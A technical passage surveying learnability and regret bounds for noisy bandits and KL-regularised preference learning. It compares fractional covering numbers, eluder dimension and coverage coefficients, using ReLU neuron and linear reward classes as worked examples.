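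Measures without finite character can decide learnability when rewards are noisy. Chen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction*, define the fractional covering number of a reward class F at tolerance Δ as

N(Δ) = min_p max_{f in F} 1 / p( a : f(a_f) − f(a) ≤ Δ ),

where p is a distribution over actions and a_f is the best action under f. (For infinite classes, the minimum and maximum become an infimum and a supremum.) The learner must fix p in advance, and an opponent then picks the function under which p is least likely to hit a nearly optimal action. N(Δ) is the average number of draws from p until the first hit. With K actions it is at most K, because p can be uniform.

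For rewards between 0 and 1 with Gaussian noise of variance 1, let T*(Δ) be the number of rounds needed to bring the average regret down to Δ. Chen and colleagues prove that, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

log N(2Δ) ≤ T*(Δ) ≤ N(Δ/2)/Δ².

A class is therefore learnable under this noise exactly when N(Δ) is finite for every Δ > 0. Hanneke and Wang reached the same condition for arbitrary bounded noise. They require the "generalized maximin volume", which equals 1/N(Δ), to be positive at every Δ.

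The upper bound comes from a simple method. It draws somewhat more than N actions from p, so that one of them is almost certainly nearly optimal, and runs a standard bandit algorithm on this finite list. The method's regret is of order √(N·T), plus the tolerance Δ per round.

The lower bound has an equally short proof when each reward is a single bit. Hanneke and Wang (2026), in *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Adversarial Noisy Bandits*, run a successful learner for T rounds with fair coin tosses in place of rewards. With probability 2^(−T), the tosses all match the rewards the true function would have given. So if the learner's final action is nearly optimal at least half the time with real rewards, it is nearly optimal with probability at least 2^(−T−1) in the coin-toss run. The coin-toss run doesn't depend on the true function, so the distribution of its final action is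 a valid choice of p. Hence N is at most 2^(T+1), and T is at least log₂N − 1. Comparisons are also single bits, so the argument covers learning from preferences too.

None of this contradicts the impossibility theorem, because N doesn't have finite character. A minimax argument shows that one can usually prove a lower bound on N by giving a distribution over functions for which every action is unlikely to be nearly optimal. This has to be checked for all actions, not just a finite list, because a single action with reward 1 under all functions lowers N to 1. None of this contradicts the independence result either, because Hanneke and Yang's argument relies on noise-free rewards, as Chen and colleagues point out.

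### Neurons, linear functions and the missing rate

The values of N for neurons in this part are deductions from the definition. If M hidden caps don't overlap, any distribution p gives at least one of them a probability of at most 1/M, so N is at least M. Placing the cap at random, as in the lower bound on the DEC, gives a slightly better lower bound of 1/s, where s is the fraction of the sphere that a cap covers. For ten inputs, R = 1 and Δ = 0.01, 1/s is again at least 18.6 million.

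For the whole class of single ReLU neurons on the unit ball, we can find N exactly. The best action for a neuron with weight vector θ is the unit vector in the direction of θ. Since the ReLU never stretches differences, every unit vector whose inner product with this direction is at least 1 − Δ/R is within Δ of the best reward. Sampling uniformly from the sphere hits this set with probability s(Δ/R), the fraction covered by a cap of height Δ/R. No distribution can guarantee more, because for a neuron with no bias and weights of length R the nearly optimal unit vectors are exactly this cap. Hence

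N(Δ) = 1/s(Δ/R),

which is about 350 million for d = 10, R = 1 and Δ = 0.01.

Linear functions with the same limit on their weights have exactly the same N, because the nearly optimal unit vectors for ⟨θ, a⟩ with θ of length R form the same cap. Yet linear rewards need only about d²/Δ² rounds, or a million for these values, while a hidden cap needs at least on the order of 10⁹ rounds when the noise has size 1. With twenty inputs, linear rewards need about four million rounds, while the number for the cap grows by several powers of ten. The general bounds allow both outcomes, since for an average regret of 0.01 they place T* between about 15 and 8·10¹³, ignoring constants and logarithms.

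N indicates whether a class is learnable but not how fast. The method behind the upper bound uses rewards only to compare actions it has already drawn, not to choose new ones. This loses little for hidden caps, because a reward of zero reveals almost nothing about where the cap is, but it wastes nearly all the information that rewards give about linear functions. Hanneke and Yang find the same loss for noise-free linear rewards, where their covering measure is exponential in d although d queries identify the function.

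They also describe a measure that allows for adaptive choices, which is the fewest steps a decision tree needs to reach a nearly optimal action under every function. This measure is exact for every noise-free class and is at most d + 1 for linear functions. But they note that this is almost a tautology, since such a tree just describes a learning algorithm.

For noise-free rewards that are always 0 or 1, the covering measure also gives the rate. Hanneke and Yang prove that the number of queries needed for an error of ε is between about (1 − ε)/v and ln(1/ε)/v, where v is the highest probability of hitting an action of reward 1 that a fixed distribution over actions can guarantee. The learner sees only zeros until it finds a 1, so it loses nothing by planning its whole search in advance.

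For the upside-down neuron, 1 − relu(⟨a, θ⟩), N depends on the available actions. If all unit vectors are available, a random one is optimal with probability at least 1/2, so N is at most 2 at every tolerance, even though the eluder dimension is exponential. Adding the zero vector, which is always optimal, lowers N to 1.

On the slice that gives the neuron a bias, however, N is exponential. An example is the set of upside-down neurons whose bias is 1/√2 and whose remaining weight vector has length 1/√2. Each has a single best action, and its reward falls linearly with distance from that action along the weight direction. The nearly optimal actions form a cap of height 2Δ in d − 1 dimensions. For d = 11 and Δ = 0.005, N is at least about 350 million, although concave rewards like these need only a polynomial number of rounds.

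| Class | N(Δ) | Rounds for average regret Δ, with noise |
|---|---|---|
| K unrelated actions | About K | About K/Δ² |
| Linear rewards on the unit ball | Exponential in d | About d²/Δ² |
| ReLU neuron on the unit ball | Same as linear | Exponential in d |
| Upside-down neuron, all unit vectors | At most 2 | About 1/Δ² |
| Upside-down neuron on the slice | Exponential in d | Polynomial in d |

Chen and colleagues narrow the gap by combining N with the DEC. Let D(Δ) be the number of rounds that the DEC alone implies. Under mild regularity conditions, T*(Δ) is at least the larger of D(Δ) and log N(2Δ), and at most of order

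D_co(Δ) · log N(Δ/2),

where D_co is the same quantity for the convex hull of the class, which contains all weighted averages of its functions. If the class is already convex, the upper bound is at most about the square of the lower one.

The bound depends only on the logarithm of N, so an exponential N contributes a factor of order d·log(1/Δ). For linear rewards, D is about d/Δ² and the product has the correct order, d²/Δ². Averages of upside-down neurons are still concave, so D_co and the bound are both polynomial on the slice. For hidden caps, D is itself exponential, so the two measures together distinguish the two kinds of neuron, which N alone cannot do.

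### When the reward function changes

All these results assume a fixed reward function. Hanneke and Wang (2026) let an adversary choose a different function from F in every round, and compare the learner with the best single action in hindsight. They prove that F is learnable in this setting exactly when the convex hull of F has finite N at every tolerance. The condition is the same whether the adversary fixes its choices in advance or reacts to the learner.

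A learnable class can become unlearnable when averages of its functions are added. In one example, F contains the functions on the interval from 0 to 1 that equal 1 on half of it and 0 on the rest. A uniformly random action is optimal half the time, so N is at most 2. But two of these functions can both equal 1 at a single point, with exactly one of them equal to 1 everywhere else. Their average is 1 at that point and ½ elsewhere. Because the adversary can choose any point, no distribution over actions is guaranteed to hit it.

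Averaging upside-down neurons on the unit sphere can make N very large, though it stays finite. One example in ten dimensions uses the 19 neurons whose weight vectors point along the positive and negative coordinate axes, leaving out the positive first axis. Each neuron gives a reward of 1 to at least half of all actions, but only the first unit vector earns 1 from all of them. At Δ = 0.005, N rises from at most 2 for single neurons to more than 10¹³ for their averages. Rewards that differ between people can have the same effect when many actions please each person but few please everyone. A large N doesn't prove that finding such an action takes long. Hanneke and Wang determine which classes are learnable against an adversary, but their proof loses an exponential factor in the rate.

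## What a reference model and a KL penalty change

The lower bounds for hidden caps assume the learner has no information about where the good actions are. But preference training of a language model starts from a reference model, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, and penalises departures from it. This penalty changes what the learner has to find, and several papers from 2025 and 2026 use it to prove regret that grows only logarithmically in T. Some of their bounds contain no eluder dimension.

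### The regularised optimum

Fix a prompt, and let π_ref(a) be the probability that the reference model gives answer a. The KL-regularised objective for a policy π is

J(π) = E_π[r(a)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref), with KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[log(π(a)/π_ref(a))].

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies are equal, and β sets the strength of the penalty. (Many papers write η for 1/β.) To find the best policy, define

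π*(a) = π_ref(a)·exp(r(a)/β)/Z, with Z = E_ref[exp(r(a)/β)].

Solving this for r(a) and substituting into the objective gives

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is greatest when π = π*, so π* is the unique optimum. Any other policy falls short of it by β·KL(π‖π*), and regret in this setting is the sum of these shortfalls. Adding a constant to every reward leaves π* unchanged, which is why comparisons are enough to learn it.

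If rewards lie between 0 and R, then exp(r(a)/β) is at most exp(R/β) and Z is at least 1. Hence

π*(a) ≤ exp(R/β)·π_ref(a) for every answer a.

For R = 1, the factor is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 485 million at β = 0.05.

A hidden good answer can therefore matter only as far as the reference model already produces it. Suppose that a set of answers has reward 1, all others have reward 0, and the reference model picks from the set with probability q. Finding the set raises the best value of the objective from 0 to

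β·log(1 + q·(exp(1/β) − 1)).

When q is one in a million, this value is 0.002 at β = 0.1 and 0.31 at β = 0.05. The set starts to matter when q is around exp(−1/β).

We can apply this to the ReLU caps for ten inputs, scaled up so that the reward at the centre is 1. If the reference model picks unit vectors uniformly, a cap has probability at most one in 18.6 million. At both earlier values of β, finding the cap improves the objective by less than 0.0001, partly because the reward is close to 1 only near the centre. At β = 0.03, the gain is about 0.1. With more inputs, the caps are even rarer, and the penalty has to be weaker for finding one to improve the objective noticeably. Under a moderate penalty, a learner can ignore the caps and lose almost nothing in the objective, although the eluder dimension of the class is unchanged.

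### Greedy sampling

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a learner that does not deliberately explore. In each round, the learner draws one answer from its current policy and one from the reference model, and a person compares them. The learner then fits a reward function r̂ to all comparisons so far by maximum likelihood and takes the regularised optimum for r̂ as its next policy. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

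The analysis depends on the fact that the shortfall in each round is at most

(1/β)·E_π′[(r̂(a) − r(a))²],

where π′ is the regularised optimum for some weighted average of r̂ and r. (For comparisons, one first shifts r̂ by a suitable constant.) At β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 in the estimated reward costs at most 0.001. Without the penalty, choosing the answer that looks best can cost 0.02. If errors shrink like 1/√t, their squares shrink like 1/t and add up to about log T instead of √T.

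For N candidate reward functions, the proof gives regret of order

(1/β)·exp(2/β)·E·log(N·T/δ).

(The theorem itself states only one factor of exp(1/β). For general preferences, the proof has exp(9/β), which is about 10³⁹ at β = 0.1.) The quantity E is a version of the eluder dimension that adds up uncertainties instead of counting inputs:

E = max Σₜ min{1, uₜ²}, with uₜ = max |g(xₜ)| / √(λ + Σ_{i<t} g(xᵢ)²).

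The inputs xₜ are pairs of answers, and the outer maximum is over all sequences of T pairs. The function g is the difference between any two functions in the difference class. An eluder sequence of length m at scale √λ makes E at least m/2.

For a ReLU class, E still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. At λ = 1, each comparison of a cap centre with the zero input adds 1 to the sum, so for ten inputs E equals T until T exceeds 18.6 million. A larger λ makes E smaller, but the proof only works for λ of order log(N·T/δ), and the regret bound contains that same factor, so the bound is no better than the trivial one until T passes that number. The learner's actual regret can be tiny, since at β = 0.1 these caps are worth almost nothing.

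### Optimism under a penalty

The factor exp(2/β) appears because the errors that matter are those under π′, while the data come from other policies. Optimism avoids this factor. If the estimated reward is at least as high as the true reward everywhere, the learner's policy, which is based on that estimate, gives more weight to overestimated answers than π′ does, so the squared error under π′ is no greater than under the learner's policy.

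Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2026), in *The Tilted Sampling Problem*, use this for learners that observe noisy rewards directly. Their Upper Confidence Sampling draws answers from the regularised optimum for the upper bound Uₜ, and its regret is at most of order

min{√(D·T), D/β}, with D = (1 + γ)·E′,

up to logarithms. Here γ is of order log N for a finite class, and E′ is a sum like E for single answers, with λ = 1 and no limit of 1 on each term. A version of Thompson sampling has the same rate on average over the learner's prior. Their general bound for policies that merely stay within the confidence limits, which can include greedy ones, contains an extra factor of exp(1/β).

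The cap centres make E′ at least 18.6 million too. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh show that E′ is at most of order T^(a/(a+2)) when the eluder dimension is of order ε^(−a). For a neuron with bounded weights and ten inputs, a is at most 10, so the regret bound is of order T^(5/6)/β, which is sublinear in T but grows much faster than log T.

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, replace the KL divergence with E_ref[f(π(a)/π_ref(a))] for a convex function f. Choosing f(x) = x·log x gives back the KL penalty. Their optimistic algorithm learns from comparisons with regret of order

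(1/β)·C_f·E·log(N·T/δ),

where E is the same quantity as for greedy sampling and therefore exponential for a ReLU class. The constant C_f is 1 for the KL penalty. A second algorithm has no eluder term: its shortfall is of order p/T for a reward model with p parameters. But this holds only in the limit of large T, and for a hidden cap that limit can lie beyond the long wait for a first answer inside the cap.

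The choice of f also determines which hidden answers matter. The limits below follow from the formulas for the optimum when rewards are between 0 and 1.

| Penalty | Largest possible π*(a)/π_ref(a) at β = 0.1 | At β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 22,000 | 485 million |
| KL plus chi-squared, f(x) = x·log x + (x − 1)² | About 5 | About 10 |
| Forward KL, f(x) = −log x | No limit | No limit |

If a single answer has reward 1, the optimal policy under the forward KL penalty gives it a probability of about 1 − β, or 90% at β = 0.1, however rarely the reference model produces it. The learner therefore has to search for the answer just as it would without a penalty. The regret bound is still logarithmic in T, but C_f is now the largest ratio of π* to π_ref, which is about 0.9/q for an answer with reference probability q.

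### Regret bounds without an eluder dimension

Greedy sampling does not need the eluder term at all, as Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, prove. Their regret bound for a finite class is of order

(1/β)·exp(2/β)·log T·log(N·T/δ).

The proof of the logarithmic bound first covers observed rewards and then extends to Bradley–Terry and general preferences. The probabilities that any two regularised optima assign to the same answer differ by a factor of at most exp(2/β). All the earlier policies have therefore sampled the answers that π′ is likely to give, though at a reduced rate. After t rounds, the mean squared error under π′ is at most of order exp(2/β)·log(N·T/δ)/t, and summing over t gives the logarithm. The argument does not use the worst-case sequence of inputs.

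For neurons with bounded weights, log N at a fixed accuracy grows only about linearly with the number of inputs. The bound no longer depends exponentially on d, but it now depends exponentially on 1/β. For a class of 18.6 million caps, with δ = 0.01 and all constants set to 1, the bound falls below T after about 1,600 rounds at β = 1 and after about 7·10¹² rounds at β = 0.1.

Wang and colleagues point out that optimism has the better guarantee when the penalty is weak. The comparison is roughly between exp(2/β) and E. At β = 0.1, exp(2/β) is 485 million, more than the 18.6 million caps for ten inputs but far less than the 10¹⁵ for twenty.

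Any bound that depends on the class only through log N must include a factor exponential in 1/β. Suppose the reference model chooses uniformly among exp(1/β) answers, exactly one of which has reward 1. The class needs one reward function for each answer that could be the good one, so log N is only 1/β. The optimal policy gives the good answer a probability of about one half, and until the learner finds that answer, each round adds about β·log 2 to the regret. Finding it takes on the order of exp(1/β) trials, so the regret is at least of order β·exp(1/β). This is a deduction, and it leaves open whether the exponent 2/β can be lowered to 1/β.

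*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) finds nearly the exact regret rate for K unrelated answers. When β is at least √(K/T), an optimistic algorithm has regret of order (K/β)·log²T, and no algorithm can do better than order (K/β)·log T. The general eluder bound gives K²/β for the same problem, because both E and log N are of order K. When β is below √(K/T), the rate is √(K·T), the same as without a penalty. With a thousand answers and a million rounds, the rate changes at β ≈ 0.03.

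### Coverage in place of the eluder dimension

The density-ratio bound compares every policy with the reference model, but some other distribution may cover the policies better. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, define the coverability coefficient of a policy class. For one-step problems, it is the smallest number C for which some distribution μ satisfies

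π(a) ≤ C·μ(a) for every policy π in the class and every answer a.

For a finite set of answers, C equals Σₐ max_π π(a). With only two answers, C is at most 2 for any set of policies. Taking μ = π_ref shows that C is at most exp(R/β) when the policies are regularised optima. In problems with H steps, the same condition applies to the state–action pairs that the policies reach at each step.

Their theorem concerns GOLF, an existing optimistic algorithm, and ordinary rewards without a penalty. Its regret is at most of order

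H·√(C·T·log(T·H·|F|/δ)·log T),

where F is a class of value functions that stays closed when one applies the Bellman equation to its members. The learner doesn't need to know μ. The class enters only through log |F|, or its log covering number if F is infinite.

Call an answer fresh until the probabilities that past policies gave it add up to C·μ(a). The algorithm plays fresh answers in at most about 2C rounds in total. Once an answer is no longer fresh, the past policies together have given it at least as much probability as the current policy does. So in most rounds, a function that fits the past data on average must also be accurate for the current policy. The algorithm still uses optimism, but the analysis no longer involves arbitrary sequences of inputs.

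μ must cover more than the best policy. In the hidden-cap problem, a distribution that always picks the centre covers the best policy perfectly, but the learner still has to find that centre. Xie and colleagues prove that several weaker kinds of coverage that suffice for learning from recorded data do not suffice for online exploration. They also introduce the SEC, which combines coverage with eluder-type measures.

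Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, bring coverage to preference learning. They start from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons by treating β·log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) as its reward function. Their algorithm, XPO, adds one term that lowers the probability of answers drawn from the reference model, which pushes the policy towards new ones. After T comparisons, the best policy found is within order

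(V + R)·exp(2R)·√(C·log(|Π|·T/δ)/T)

of the optimum, up to logarithms. Here Π is the policy class, which must contain π*, and V is a limit on the size of β·log(π/π_ref). Since each policy corresponds to a reward function up to a constant, log |Π| is what remains of the reward class. For a ReLU neuron, that factor is polynomial in d.

The added term makes a provable difference. In an example with two answers, where the reference model rarely gives the better one, online DPO, which just samples from its current policy, can stay at least 1/8 below the optimum for ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds, or about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01. C is at most 2 in this example, and XPO's bound has no explicit factor of exp(1/β). The exponential factor in the analyses of greedy sampling therefore reflects a real weakness of the method when β is small.

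XPO's exp(2R) factor comes instead from the flat part of the sigmoid. According to *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, earlier researchers had conjectured that such a factor might be unavoidable. The paper disproves this with the SE-POPO algorithm. In a coverage bound, though, C can still be as large as exp(R/β).

For bilinear preferences, *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* removes the factor exp(1/β) from the regret of greedy sampling. The regret is of order d⁴/(β·C_min)·log²T for any strongly convex penalty, where C_min measures how evenly the available answers cover the d features. The proof uses the curvature of the penalty instead of the density ratio. The proof also requires known features, so the result doesn't apply to a ReLU neuron with unknown weights.

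| Method | Explicit factor exponential in 1/β | What measures exploration | Size for hidden caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy sampling, Wu and colleagues (2025) | exp(2/β) | E | Exponential in d |
| Greedy sampling, Wang and colleagues | exp(2/β) | Nothing further | – |
| Optimism, Wu and colleagues (2026), KL penalty | None | E | Exponential in d |
| Upper Confidence Sampling, Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh | None | E′ | Exponential in d |
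| XPO, Xie and colleagues (2024) | None | C | At most exp(R/β) |

### Whether coverage is the same difficulty under another name

A large C may just be the old exponential search in new notation, and the hidden caps support this objection. With a uniform reference model, every unit vector is the centre of some cap, so C is exp(1/β)/Z. For ten inputs, this is within 1% of the ceiling exp(1/β) at both β = 0.1 and β = 0.05. As β approaches zero, each policy concentrates on its own cap and C grows to at least the number of caps, so the guarantee for XPO is again exponential in d.

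A large β keeps C small but also changes the goal. A policy that always plays inside a cap of reference probability q pays a penalty of at least β·log(1/q). When q is one part in 18.6 million, the penalty is at least 16.7·β, so keeping it below 0.01 requires β below 0.0006. At that value, exp(2/β) is more than 10¹⁴⁰⁰. Ji and colleagues also warn that logarithmic regularised regret does not imply low ordinary regret.

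Coverage and the eluder dimension measure different things. For upside-down caps, every regularised optimum is almost uniform and the coverage coefficient C exceeds 1 by less than one part in ten million, but the eluder dimension is as large as before.

The difference can also go the other way. For linear rewards ⟨θ, a⟩ on the unit sphere in ten dimensions, with θ of length at most 1 and β = 0.1, C is about 470, and it grows like β^(−(d−1)/2) as β shrinks. The eluder dimension of this class is only of order d·log(1/ε). So coverage is no general replacement for the eluder dimension, and it can make an easy class look hard. (These values of C are deductions from the definition.)

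The ceiling exp(R/β) is also a substantive bound, because it doesn't depend on d. With a hundred inputs, there are about 10⁷⁷ of the scaled caps, but at β = 0.1 C is still at most 22,000. The learner doesn't have to search through the caps, because answers that rare add almost nothing to the objective.

How much this helps depends on why the penalty is there. If staying close to the reference model is part of the goal, the hidden caps are mostly irrelevant and the coverage bounds are an improvement. If the penalty is only a training device and the goal is the highest reward, the objection still holds for ReLU caps. Xie and colleagues (2024) focus mainly on small β because they want models to find answers that the reference model would hardly ever give. When β is small, the ceiling is too high to be useful, and C is small only if the policies in the class overlap. They note that this can happen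 when policies are highly correlated or random. A small covering number doesn't guarantee it, since the logarithm of the number of caps for ten inputs is only about 17.
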